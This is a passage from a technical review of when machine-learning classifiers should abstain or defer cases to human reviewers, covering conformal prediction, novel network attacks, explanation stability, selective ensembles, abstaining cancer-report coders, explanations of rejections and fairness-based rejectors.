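
- `ambiguity_mask` and `novelty_mask`, which mark the cases with more than one label and with none
- `prediction_set_size` for each case, and `epsilon`, the error level
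- the shares of rejected, ambiguous and novel cases in the batch
- `error_rate`, the estimated error rate on the accepted cases

These fields are enough for a reason code, but the documented list does not include the p-values, so a reviewer could not tell from it whether a slightly different error level would have changed the code.

Two of the guide's examples would produce poor records if a developer copied them. When no prediction set in a batch has exactly one label, the library returns an `error_rate` of 0.0 as a placeholder and sets `error_rate_defined` to false. The example for audit logs writes the first field without checking the second, so a system that rejected every case would log an error rate of zero. The example for human review builds a queue that contains each case's index and the entry "needs review", but omits the two masks that show why the case needs review.

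The sample code in Calibrated Explanations' *Decision Policies Guide* attaches a reason in words to each case it defers. The reason is "high uncertainty" if the interval around the probability is wider than 0.2, "ambiguous" if the interval contains 0.5, and "moderate confidence" if the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The code stops at the first test that applies, so a case with an interval from 0.35 to 0.65 would be recorded only as "high uncertainty", even though it meets all three conditions. None of the three reasons refers to novelty. The guide also lists a fifth policy, `RAISE`, which stops the program with an error when it rejects a case, but the *Reject Policy Guide* does not mention this policy.

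### Attacks that were missing from training

Even when a classifier is well calibrated on its training classes, its confidence may not show whether an input is novel. Santillana (2026) tested this in *VX-One* with a small neural network that takes summary statistics of a single network connection as input. One output, the gate, estimates the probability that the connection is an attack. A second output divides probability among normal traffic and known attack families, such as denial of service and port scanning. The system abstains from naming a class if the highest of these probabilities is below 0.5. Under Chow's rule, this threshold treats an abstention as half as bad as an error.

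Santillana used two public collections of network traffic, UNSW-NB15 with nine attack families and CIC-IDS2017 with seven. For each family, he trained the model without that family's traffic, then tested it on that traffic. No available class is correct for these connections, so the system should abstain on all of them. The table gives averages over the families.

| Threshold | UNSW-NB15: abstained | UNSW-NB15: named as another attack | CIC-IDS2017: abstained |
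|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 55.0% | about 0% |
| 0.99 | 97.3% | 0.66% | 17.8% |

On UNSW-NB15, an operator can get more abstentions by raising the threshold. This did little on CIC-IDS2017, where even a threshold of 0.99 caught few of the attacks because the network's median top probability was at least 0.999 on five of the seven missing families. Without abstention, the network labelled an average of 94.5% of the unseen attacks as "normal" and the rest as other attacks. A low-margin trigger would not have helped, because the median gap between the two highest probabilities was 1.000 on port scans. The averages give equal weight to every family, including two with only one and five test connections, but the failure is also clear on the largest families. At a threshold of 0.5, the system abstained on practically none of the 57,103 denial-of-service connections and 23,840 port scans.

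The same network was almost perfectly calibrated on CIC-IDS2017 when trained on all the families, with an average calibration error of at most 0.001. That result covers only families in the training data. The network has to divide a total probability of 1 among the classes it trained on, so it can't assign any probability to a class outside them.

Santillana argues that a single connection from a port scan looks just like one from a harmless client, and that scanning becomes visible only across many connections over time. If so, the attack family was new but its individual connections were not unusual, and a test for inputs unlike the training data would also miss them. His results partly support this. A detector that measured distance from normal traffic did little better than chance on its best CIC-IDS2017 family. The network's gate ranked a port scan above a normal connection only 43%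 of the time, where guessing would score 50%. But a gate built from decision trees scored 83% on the same features, and the network's gate reached 99% when Santillana put labelled port scans back into training as outliers. The features therefore did contain a usable difference, which the network had not learned from the other attacks.

Training on such outliers also raised average abstention on UNSW-NB15 from 37.5% to 87.9%, but training on examples made by adding random noise to known traffic did not raise it. On CIC-IDS2017, abstention stayed at zero even with real examples. This remedy also requires someone to have found and labelled the new attack, so the attack is no longer unseen.

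A third test trained "unknown" as its own class on 2.19 million files from EMBER2024, a collection of software files. The memory system's "anomalous unknown" output instead relied on a fixed minimum similarity. One malware family, wacatac, changed so much over time that the network recognised only 12.9% of its later files, but it labelled 85% of them "unknown" rather than naming the wrong family. But removing the "unknown" option raised macro-F1, a classification score that weights all classes equally, by 11.2 points.

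Santillana also applied conformal prediction to the gate on these files, with an error level of 0.1. Over twelve later weeks, between 89.5% and 93.5% of the prediction sets contained the true label, close to the intended 90%. On a separate challenge set, where 98.7% of the files came from unknown families, 27% of the sets for malware contained the true label. These files were too different from the calibration cases for the guarantee to apply. A set that misses the label "malware" may be empty, which sends the file to an analyst, or it may contain only "benign", which lets the file through. The 27% figure does not show how often each of these happened.

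### Sparse data and drift

A confidence score can also measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) distinguishes uncertainty caused by sparse data, such as a new user with no history, from uncertainty caused by drift, where the data are plentiful but the world has changed. His theorem, which he acknowledges is simple, is that raising a threshold never lowers accuracy on the accepted cases if, at every possible threshold, the cases just below it are no more accurate on average than those above it. In the example of ten invented digits, the mistake made at 0.97 confidence breaks this condition.

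Doku tested the distinction on 100,000 film ratings from MovieLens. A model predicted each rating, and its confidence was the number of earlier ratings for the user or the film, whichever was smaller. For new users, who have no earlier ratings, he used the film's count. He then withheld the least confident predictions and measured the error on the rest. In the drift test, he trained the model on earlier ratings and had it predict later ones. The table gives the root-mean-square error in rating points.

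| Share withheld | New users, by count | Drift, by count | Drift, at random | Drift, by ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 | 1.028 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.026 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.024 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 | 1.025 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.028 | 1.001 |

For new users, every further abstention reduced the error on the remaining predictions. Under drift, the error fell at first and then rose above its starting point. It rose in three of the five steps, as often as when Doku withheld predictions at random. A large count means the model has seen many ratings, but they may reflect tastes that have since changed. In the ensemble column, where abstention is based on disagreement between five copies of the model, the error rose in only one step.

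The drift result comes from one dataset and the differences are small, so the count of rising steps is weak evidence by itself. The steady fall for new users is more convincing. Doku found similar patterns in online shopping and hospital data, where he attributes most of the uncertainty to sparse data.

Recalibration did not fix the problem. Doku divided the later ratings into four blocks and reset the thresholds for each block using the one before. He reports a slightly higher average error than with fixed thresholds, 1.032 compared with 1.028. The whole difference comes from the first block, which had no earlier block for setting thresholds, and the two methods were practically equal in the other three. Scores based on how recent the user's and film's ratings were did better than counts, with an error of 1.018 after withholding 25%. Combining recency with counts made the results worse again,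 because the combined model relied heavily on the counts.

Santillana found a similar limit on network traffic when he trained on earlier days and tested on a later wave of port scans, an attack family missing from the training data. Refitting the calibration on the preceding block of traffic left the calibration error at about 0.55. Retraining the network on that block raised the share of attack and normal pairs that the gate ranked correctly from 56% to 84% at best. The calibration error did not fall, so a threshold on the gate's probability would still have been unreliable.

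## Unstable or poor explanations as a reason to defer

The triggers in the last two sections test a classifier's scores. But a classifier can reach a confident, correct answer for a bad reason. For example, a model might correctly predict that an applicant will default on a loan but base most of that prediction on the applicant's sex. A confidence threshold would not stop this prediction, although a loan officer who saw the explanation might. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) argue that a system should abstain whenever it cannot explain a prediction satisfactorily, even if the prediction may be right. One of their reasons is that a poor explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

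### Training a rejector on explanations

Their system has a predictor f, an explainer e that produces a feature attribution, and a rejector. The rejector gives each explanation a quality score φ and compares it with a threshold τ:

output = abstain, if φ(x, f, e) < τ; otherwise the prediction and its explanation

When the system abstains it withholds both, so the reviewer starts from the bare case.

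The team's algorithm, REX, learns the quality score from attributions labelled "good" or "poor", each with automatic measurements of its stability and faithfulness. To measure stability, REX runs the explainer ten times on the same case and averages the correlation between the results, which can differ because the team's usual explainer, KernelSHAP, relies on random sampling. Faithfulness is how well the attribution matches what the model computes. Changing the features that the attribution marks as relevant should move the prediction, and changing the others should not.

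On five public datasets, the team counted an explanation as good only if it was plausible and was not among the least stable 10% or the least faithful 10%. The team simulated human judgments of plausibility with lists of features that should or should not matter. For example, the tumour's stage should matter for breast cancer surgery, while race and sex should not matter for COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. An explanation was plausible if it treated more than half of the listed features correctly.

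Annotators can also flag individual features whose scores look wrong, and REX uses the flags to create more training examples. It copies a good explanation, slightly alters only the flagged scores, and keeps the label "good". For a poor explanation, it alters only the scores that nobody flagged. The extra examples improved the results by about 2%. The rejector is a support vector machine, a standard classifier, trained on about 800 labelled explanations for most of the datasets. A designer can set τ to match the number of cases reviewers can handle.

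The table shows how often each method ranked a random good explanation above a random poor one, where guessing would score 0.50. The four baselines scored cases by the classifier's confidence, the novelty of the case, the novelty of the explanation, and a model of human preferences adapted from earlier work.

| Prediction task | Poor explanations | REX | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer surgery (synthetic patients) | 33% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
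| Asleep or awake, from brain signals | 60% | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Gender, from attributes of a face | 33% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Income | 27% | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 43% | 0.99 | 0.75 |

On the sleep data, confidence scored only 0.24. Predictions with poor explanations were usually the more confident ones, so a confidence threshold would have accepted them and deferred many of the well-explained ones.

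The comparison favours REX, because the team computed the labels from the same attributions and measurements that REX takes as inputs. This is clearest on COMPAS, where the two listed features are race and sex and the pass mark is above one half, so an explanation counts as plausible only if both features score exactly zero. That rule is very simple, so the score of 0.99 mostly shows that REX learned it. The failure of confidence and novelty to detect such cases is more informative.

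REX also combines different faults into one score. An explanation can score poorly because the attribution is unfaithful, which is a fault in the explainer, or because it faithfully shows that the model gives weight to race, which is a fault in the model. The reason code "poor explanation" would be accurate for both, but a reviewer would need to know which had occurred. A system could log the stability and faithfulness measurements separately, since it computes them anyway.

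### Judgments from football viewers

The team also tested REX on human judgments, using a model that estimates the probability that a football shot will score. It trained the model on 21,337 shots, with five features such as distance to the goal and the goalkeeper's position. It then recruited 175 people who watch and play football to judge explanations for 1,050 other shots. Each participant saw 30 shots, and five people rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for how well it matched their own view of the shot.

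The team excluded careless participants and explanations on which ratings varied widely, leaving 718 of the original 1,050 explanations. It labelled those with an average rating below 3 as poor. REX ranked good explanations above poor ones 64% of the time, compared with 53% for the best baseline, 46% for confidence and 39% for novelty of the shot. This advantage is modest and applies to the easier part of the task, since in use the rejector would also have to handle explanations on which people disagree.

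Stradiotti and colleagues measured how well REX removes poor explanations, and acknowledge that it does not optimise predictive accuracy. A deferral by REX therefore means that people would probably find the explanation unsatisfactory, but it is not evidence that the prediction is wrong. The researchers suggest combining REX with an ordinary rejector.

### A stability test on one loan application

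A simpler system could skip the human labels and defer whenever an explanation is unstable. Suppose a classifier gives a loan applicant a 0.88 probability of repaying, compared with 0.60 for the average applicant. The attribution divides the difference of 0.28 among six features. The bank makes three changes to the application, each too small to matter, and recomputes the attribution after each. In this invented example, bold marks the three largest influences in each column.

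| Feature | Original | Income £100 higher | Loan £50 smaller | One more month in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | **+0.12** | **+0.11** | +0.04 | **+0.10** |
| No missed payments | **+0.09** | **+0.06** | **+0.10** | +0.03 |
| Existing debt | **+0.07** | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Time in job | +0.05 | **+0.08** | **+0.07** | **+0.07** |
| Age of account | −0.03 | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Size of loan | −0.02 | −0.02 | **+0.06** | **+0.05** |
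| Probability of repaying | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Top three shared with original | – | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The average overlap is four ninths, or 44%. If the bank requires at least 60%, the system defers the application and logs "unstable explanation". The probability moved by no more than 0.01, so a test of the classifier's confidence would have found nothing wrong.

How strict the threshold is depends on the number of features. Two random selections of three features from six overlap by 50% on average, so a 44% overlap is no better than chance. With 50 features, the average overlap by chance would be only 6%.

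The result also depends on the measure. Kendall's τ compares the whole ranking and equals the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. When income rises by £100, 12 of the 15 pairs keep their order and three reverse, so τ is 0.6. That column would pass an overlap threshold of 60% but fail a τ threshold of 0.7. If features are ranked by size alone, without regard to sign, neither measure would show that the size of the loan changed from a point against the applicant to a point in favour.

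Another measure accounts for how large the change to the input was. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use the local Lipschitz constant, which is large when a small change to the input moves the attribution a long way:

L(x) = largest value of (distance between attributions) / (distance between inputs), over inputs close to x

The usual way to estimate it is to try about 30 random neighbours of x.

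All these tests need perturbations that barely affect the prediction, since an attribution should change if the prediction does. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026), a study of attacks on internet-connected devices, kept a perturbation only if the predicted class stayed the same and the probability of an attack moved by at most 0.05.

### Uncertain predictions tend to have unstable explanations

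A log might contain both "high model variance" and "unstable explanation" for the same case, and the two often have the same cause. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) studied epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having too little relevant training data. For a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, they measured it by how much the trees' probabilities differ. They sorted the test cases of three datasets into three equal groups by uncertainty and added slight random noise to 50 cases from each group. For every dataset and noise level, the attributions were most stable in the low group, somewhat less stable in the middle group and much less stable in the high group.

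In a larger test, they counted an explanation as stable if Kendall's τ was at least 0.7, and withheld the explanations of the most uncertain cases. They reported how many stable explanations remained, which lets readers calculate how many of the withheld ones were unstable.

| Dataset | Unstable, all cases | Unstable, most uncertain 10% | Unstable, most uncertain 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 36% | 38% | 45% |
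| Dry beans | 19% | 89% | 37% |
| Rice varieties | 12% | 67% | 25% |

Very high uncertainty is a good sign of an unstable explanation in the beans and rice data, but in the wine data it is hardly better than picking cases at random. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to the wine data's subjective quality labels, which leave the model about equally uncertain on all cases.

Even where uncertainty and explanation instability are strongly related, uncertainty cannot replace a stability test as the basis for the recorded reason. If a system deferred the most uncertain half of the cases and logged "unstable explanation" without testing stability, that reason would be false for most of those cases in all three datasets.

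The larger test may also overstate how strong the relationship is in practice, because it pools ten noise levels. Adding noise raises uncertainty and makes explanations less stable, so the two will appear related even if uncertainty is a poor predictor of which cases have unstable explanations at a given noise level. The same applies to the team's test on photographs of tomato leaves, where average uncertainty and average stability had a perfect negative rank correlation across seven noise levels. The comparison of the three groups is better evidence because it held the noise level fixed.

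These results do not necessarily conflict with the finding that confidence is a poor guide to explanation quality. Stradiotti and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between class probabilities, and their labels also depended on whether an explanation was plausible. If all the trees in a random forest make the same prediction by relying on race, the explanation would be stable and the uncertainty low, but a person would still have good reason to object.

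### When the explainer is at fault

REX measures stability by rerunning the explainer on the same case with the same model, so any variation must come from the explainer's own random sampling. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) studied this variation by running several explainers 50 times on each of 50 cases per dataset. Its measure, k-stability, is the number of top-ranked features whose scores stay clearly apart across runs. If k is 2, a reviewer can rely on the order of the first two features but not on the third.

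They compared SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs around one case. For a random forest, SHAP had at least as many reliable top features as LIME on 74% of cases in a heart disease dataset, 96% in a mobile phone dataset and all cases in two others. In the last two datasets, SHAP's scores were practically identical on every run.

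A bank could remove some instability by changing the explainer or drawing more samples. If it deferred such a case instead, a person would have extra work because the program had used too little computation. In the experiments by Stradiotti and colleagues, KernelSHAP used only 100 samples per explanation. Stability alone was also a weak indicator of poor explanations. On the sleep data it scored 0.57, while a version of REX that assessed only plausibility scored 0.76, almost as high as the full system's 0.77.

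More samples do not help when two methods identify different models as stable. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three neural networks to recognise lung diseases on chest X-rays. They used two attribution methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, to highlight the parts of each image that influenced the prediction, and compared the highlighted areas before and after fine-tuning, the second phase of training. The table gives the area highlighted both times as a share of the area highlighted at least once.

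| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Only these top two change places, although the paper calls this a complete reversal. The difference between methods is larger for some diseases. On COVID-19 images, the average overlap for InceptionV3 was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other, so a rule that required an overlap of 0.5 would accept an image with average overlap under the first method and defer it under the second.

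This experiment compared two phases of training and did not perturb the images, so it cannot show how a test like the bank's would behave. It also covered only two closely related methods. But it gives a good reason to name the attribution method in the reason code, since someone can check a claim like "unstable under Grad-CAM++". Elangovan and Ting want regulators to go further and require manufacturers of medical AI to specify the method and revalidate the device if the method changes.

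To separate changes in explanations from changes in accuracy, the experiment used only the 2,430 of 3,354 images that all three networks classified correctly in both phases. Because it excluded misclassified images, it cannot show whether unstable explanations are more common among errors. It does show that the highlighted area can change a great deal while the prediction remains correct.

### When retrained models disagree

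Retraining a model with a different random seed can change its predictions as well as its explanations. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2022) introduced a system that trains several copies of a model from different seeds and has each copy vote on the case. The system then calculates how likely a vote at least as one-sided would be if each copy had chosen between the two leading classes by tossing a coin, and abstains if that probability is above a limit α.

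With α at 0.05, five copies can never produce an answer, because even a unanimous vote would occur by chance 6.25% of the time. Ten copies need at least nine votes for one class, and twenty need at least fifteen if every vote goes to one of two classes. In return, for any input, the probability that the system gives a different answer from the one most retrained models would give is at most α, though that majority answer may still be wrong.

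On German Credit, a small dataset of loan applicants, at least two of 24 single models disagreed on 57% of the test applicants. Ensembles of 20 models abstained on 16.5% of the applicants and never contradicted one another on the rest. On the other six datasets tested, the ensembles abstained on less than 4% of cases.

The published accuracies show that these were good cases to defer. An ordinary majority vote correctly classified 74.7% of German Credit applicants. The system with abstention correctly classified 66.4% of all applicants, or about 80% of those it decided. The difference implies that the majority vote would have been right on only about half of the applicants the system deferred.

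Models that make the same predictions can still produce different explanations. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black and colleagues prove that two models can assign the same class to every input while their gradients differ arbitrarily almost everywhere. A gradient measures how the model's output responds to a small change in each feature, and many attribution methods rely on it. On the German Credit dataset, attributions from two retrained models for the same applicant shared only 27% of their top five features. This was barely above the baseline of 20%, which is the overlap between different applicants explained by the same model. On a larger dataset of Taiwanese borrowers, the overlap was 76%, compared with a baseline of 55%.

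The system abstains only when the votes conflict, so if all 20 copies approve a loan for different reasons, it approves the loan. This is reasonable if only the decision matters, and averaging the copies' attributions makes the explanation more consistent. But a refused applicant who wants to know what to change has more reason to complain, because the advice might have been different with another random seed.

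### Stable explanations of wrong answers

A stability threshold would be more useful if stable explanations usually accompanied correct predictions. In *Decision-Calibrated Explainable AI for Reliability-Aware Clinical Predictions*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Adejumobi and Adeniya (2026) tested this on predictions of whether hospital patients would die during their stay. Their system perturbs a patient's data and measures how much the prediction and the attribution change. It then labels the prediction "accept," "accept with caution," or "defer."

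On a subset of 1,000 patients, the relationship between explanation stability and accuracy depended on the type of model. For logistic regression, accuracy rose steadily with stability. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, often gave stable predictions that were wrong. For a neural network, accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with stability, and unstable attributions did not consistently accompany errors. The paper concludes that explanation stability alone is not a universal sign that a prediction is reliable.

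The structure of decision trees probably explains part of the XGBoost result. A tree compares features with fixed cut-offs, such as an age of 65. If a perturbation doesn't move any feature across a cut-off, the output stays the same, whether it is right or wrong.

Deferring cases with unstable explanations can also lead to more deferrals from the model that predicts better. In Tolay's study of network attacks, XGBoost had the best overall predictive performance, but its top features changed more under perturbation than those of a random forest. A company that applied the same limit on these changes to both models would defer more cases from XGBoost.

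### What to withhold

The strongest reason to defer when an explanation is unstable is that a reviewer can't tell from it what to check. In the loan example, an officer who saw the original attribution would verify the applicant's existing debt, but if the loan changed by £50, debt would be near the bottom of the list. If the bank must give reasons for a refusal, it should not send the applicant a list that such a small change would alter.

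However, a system can respond to an unstable or poor explanation without deferring the decision. Mikriukov and colleagues propose withholding only the explanation, or sending uncertain cases to a slower, more thorough explainer. The classifier still decides the case, so coverage does not fall. Zhu and colleagues choose the explanation by the type of uncertainty. When epistemic uncertainty is high, their system rejects the attribution and reports that the model lacks training data for such cases. When the classes overlap, it shows the nearest training case with a different label, so the reader can see what would have to differ for the label to change. Otherwise it shows an attribution.

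Testing every explanation can be slow. Tolay took 701 seconds to explain 5,000 predictions by a random forest, compared with 1.5 seconds for XGBoost. The loan test computes four attributions for each application, so at the same speed it would take about 47 minutes for 5,000 random-forest predictions.

A stable and faithful explanation may show that the model relied on race. Withholding only the explanation would then be a mistake, because the bank would issue the same decision and conceal the evidence against it. This is the strongest case for sending the decision itself to a person, and a stability test would not detect the problem.

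## Cancer reports and fairness rules: explaining an abstention to a person

Even an accurate reason code, such as "low confidence", may give the reviewer little information about the case. A separate program can estimate afterwards which parts of the input mattered. This estimate is often more useful to the reviewer, but it is a reconstruction and may be wrong.

### Learning to abstain on cancer reports

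Cancer registries in the United States code each tumour from pathology reports, which describe what doctors found in tissue samples. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020), in *Why I'm not Answering*, trained a neural network to do part of this coding for SEER, the registry programme of the National Cancer Institute. They had about 320,000 reports from Louisiana and Kentucky and kept 20% for testing. The network performs six tasks on each report, including identifying the organ where the cancer began (70 classes) and the type of tumour tissue (547 classes).

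Each task has an extra class, "abstain", although nobody labelled any report that way. The network learns to use the class through the penalty that training tries to minimise:

penalty = (1 − a) × C + α × ln(1 / (1 − a))

Here a is the probability of "abstain", and α sets the size of the penalty for abstaining. C, the ordinary penalty for a wrong answer, equals −ln(q), where q is the recorded class's share of the probability that the network gives to the real classes.

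Suppose the recorded organ is the breast, q is 0.2 and α is 0.5. Without abstention, the penalty is 1.61. If the network moves half of its probability to "abstain", the penalty falls to 1.15. If q is 0.9, the same move raises the penalty from 0.11 to 0.40. Abstaining lowers the penalty only if C exceeds α, which here means that q is below about 0.61. The recorded class is available only during training, so to abstain on new reports the network has to learn which wording tends to accompany its mistakes.

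In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, Schuster (2024) distinguishes merged abstention, in which one model learns both to classify and to abstain, from attached abstention, in which the rejector is separate, as with the confidence thresholds in earlier sections.

Dhaubhadel and colleagues adjusted α during training. They wanted at least 95% accuracy on each task with abstention on no more than half the reports, and prioritized the abstention limit if they could not achieve both.

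| Task | Accuracy without abstention | Abstained | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (such as malignant) | 97.9% | 0% | 97.9% |
| Organ | 92.0% | 24.5% | 98.8% |
| Side of the body | 91.3% | 43.9% | 98.5% |
| Tissue type | 77.6% | 38.8% | 90.3% |
| Grade | 76.7% | 24.1% | 83.4% |
| Part of the organ | 65.1% | 20.4% | 73.7% |

Three tasks met the accuracy target. An ordinary network without the extra class was just as accurate on the reports that the abstaining network kept, so the benefit came from choosing which reports to defer. The published figures imply that the ordinary network would have named the right organ on about 71% of the deferred reports. Registry staff would therefore review three to four reports for each error avoided. The study did not test whether a simple confidence threshold on the ordinary network would have chosen them equally well.

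The network often abstained on different reports for different tasks, which limited how many reports it could code completely. When it had to answer on behaviour, organ, side and tissue type together, it kept 33% of reports and got all four right on 90% of those. With grade added, it kept 28% and got all five right on 76% of those. The abstention rate also depends on the data, even when α stays the same. On reports from Utah and New Jersey, the network abstained on the organ 28.9% of the time.

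### The words behind an abstention

The team used LIME, one of the explainers from the previous section, to find out why the network abstained. For text, LIME removes random sets of words from a report and runs the network on each altered version. It then gives each word a weight for its effect on the class the network chose. If the network abstained, a positive weight means the word pushed it towards abstention. The team needed 100,000 altered versions of each report to get stable results.

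For breast, lung and prostate cancer, the team compared 320 correctly classified reports with 320 on which the network abstained from naming the organ. Between 46% and 75% of the abstained reports contained the organ's name, the most obvious clue. Among the breast cancer reports, the word stem "metast", as in "metastasis", appeared in 53% of the abstained reports and 47% of the correct ones. LIME marked the stem as important in 90% of the abstained reports that contained it, and in 71% of those the stem counted towards abstention.

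The way registries label reports makes this plausible. A registry records one original site for each tumour, and every report about that tumour gets the same label. If a breast cancer spreads to the liver, a report on the liver sample is still labelled "breast". The network may then abstain because the text and the label do not match, even if the report is clear.

Dhaubhadel and colleagues conclude that the network abstains because of metastasis, lymph nodes and discussion of several cancer sites. Their counts only partly support this. For each word, the table gives the share of abstained reports in which the word favoured abstention, counting only reports where LIME marked it as important.

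| Word or stem | Breast | Lung | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| metast | 71% | 31% | 36% |
| primary | 79% | 39% | 45% |
| lymph | 31% | 31% | 8% |
| node | 7% | 9% | 9% |

In lung and prostate reports, "metast" counted against abstention more often than for it, and "node" almost always counted against it. A reason code such as "mentions metastasis" would therefore fit many of the abstained breast reports but mislead the reviewer on most of the lung reports where LIME marked the word.

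The paper also reports that LIME's weights separate abstained reports from correct ones far better than the presence of a word does. Part of this advantage comes from how the comparison is set up. The weights measure support for the class "breast" in a correct breast cancer report, but support for the class "abstain" in an abstained one. The word "breast" supports the first class and opposes the second, so the sign of its weight would tend to differ between the two reports whatever made the network abstain.

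The team also had no independent record of the reasons for abstention to check LIME's results against. When they read reports by hand, they found some with no information about the true label, some with conflicting information and some with incorrect information, but counting these would have taken too much expert time. Such categories could be more useful to registry staff than a list of words, since staff would need to find another document if a report had no information, but read the report carefully if its information conflicted.

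### The smallest change and the fewest features

LIME's weights are estimates, but for simple models some explanations of a rejection can be computed exactly, including counterfactual explanations. *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2022) defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the input that raises the classifier's certainty to the threshold. The size of a change is the sum of the sizes of the changes to each feature, which favours explanations that change only a few features.

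An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the rejection, whatever values the other features take. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, find the smallest such set for a linear classifier with two thresholds.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on income and savings:

score = 4 × income + savings − 2.5

The bank rescales income, which runs from £0 to £100,000, and savings, which run from £0 to £50,000, to values between 0 and 1. It approves the loan at a score of 1 or more, refuses it at −1 or less, and sends every other application to a loan officer. All three applicants below have £30,000 in savings, which rescales to 0.6.

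| Applicant | Income | Score | Smallest change that leads to a decision | Fewest features that guarantee deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | £50,000 | 0.1 | £22,500 more income: approved | income |
| Ben | £45,000 | −0.1 | £22,500 less income: refused | income |
| Cara | £70,000 | 0.9 | £2,500 more income: approved | income and savings |

To compute Ann's abductive explanation, we first fix her income at 0.5 and let her savings vary. The lowest possible score is 4 × 0.5 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the highest is 4 × 0.5 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5. Both lie between the thresholds, so her income alone guarantees deferral. If we fix her savings instead, the score can range from −1.9 to 2.1, so her savings alone do not guarantee it. The loan officer learns that verifying Ann's savings cannot move her application out of the deferral band, but correcting her income might.

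Cara's score is just below the approval threshold. Holding her income fixed still allows scores from 0.3 to 1.3, some of which are approvals, so the guarantee needs both features. The model has only two features, so the officer learns nothing from this. The counterfactual is much more useful because it shows that a small error in her recorded income could have caused the deferral.

Ben's counterfactual, that he would be refused if he earned less, is correct but useless as advice. If the bank wants to tell him how to get the loan, it has to search only for changes that lead to approval. The smallest of these is £27,500 more income. The answer also depends on how income and savings are rescaled to make changes in them comparable.

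A counterfactual can help separate ambiguity from novelty when one score covers both. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues studied classifiers that compare a case with prototypes, which are typical examples of each class. One of their certainty scores is (d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁), where d₁ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype and d₂ is the squared distance to the nearest one from another class. Squared distances of 1 and 1.02 give a score of about 0.01, as do 100 and 102, though the first case lies between two classes and the second is far from both. A log of the score would not distinguish them, but a counterfactual could, because the distant case would need a much larger change to reach a reasonable threshold.

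The guarantee in an abductive explanation holds only within the assumed ranges. If savings could reach £100,000, Ann's score could rise to 1.5, and her income would no longer guarantee deferral. The explanations can also be too long to read. Fernandes and Rocha tested their method on ten datasets, and the average explanation of a rejection used 2 of 30 features on breast cancer data, 44 of 57 on spam emails and 533 of 784 pixels on handwritten digits. They also tested an older method that gives the same guarantee but doesn't ensure the smallest set of features. On heart disease data, the older method's explanations were shorter on average, with 6.61 features compared with 6.84. This should be impossible if the new method always finds the smallest set, so there is probably an error in the program or the published figures.

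### Recovering a known cause

Exact methods need access to the model's internals, but *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) proposes a method that works on any rejector without that access. The method generates inputs similar to the rejected case, records which ones the system rejects, and fits a small decision tree to the results. The explanation is either the features the tree relies on or a counterfactual computed from it.

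They also tested their explanations on rejections with a known cause, which the cancer study could not do. They added random noise to 30% of the features and kept only cases that the system rejected because of the noise. A perfect explanation would list the noisy features. Across three classifiers and four datasets, the tree's features included 18% to 58% of the noisy features on average, and the counterfactuals included 4% to 50%.

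Some of the missing features may not have affected the rejection, so these figures may understate how well the method works. Short explanations will also leave out some features. But the tree itself can be wrong. For one classifier on a liver fibrosis dataset, the tree rejected the original case only 31% of the time, so most of those explanations came from a tree that would have accepted the case. A program can detect this by running the tree on the original case before showing anyone the explanation.

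### Withholding predictions that look discriminatory

The previous section ended with a model that relies on race and has a stable, faithful explanation. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, built a rejector that tests directly for discrimination. Their system, IFAC, works in four steps:

1. It trains an ordinary classifier.
2. It searches the classifier's predictions on separate cases for rules that link a demographic group and other features to an outcome. It keeps a rule if the outcome applies to at least 85% of the group but to fewer than half of the people who share only the other features. The difference must also be statistically significant.
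3. If a new case matches a rule, IFAC finds the ten most similar people in a reference group, such as white men, and the ten most similar people outside it. The prediction counts as unfair if the share with a favourable recorded outcome is more than 0.3 higher in the reference group.
4. It compares the classifier's confidence with a threshold, which differs for fair and unfair predictions.

| | Confident | Uncertain |
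|---|---|---|
| Looks fair | keep the prediction | defer |
| Looks unfair | defer | reverse the prediction |

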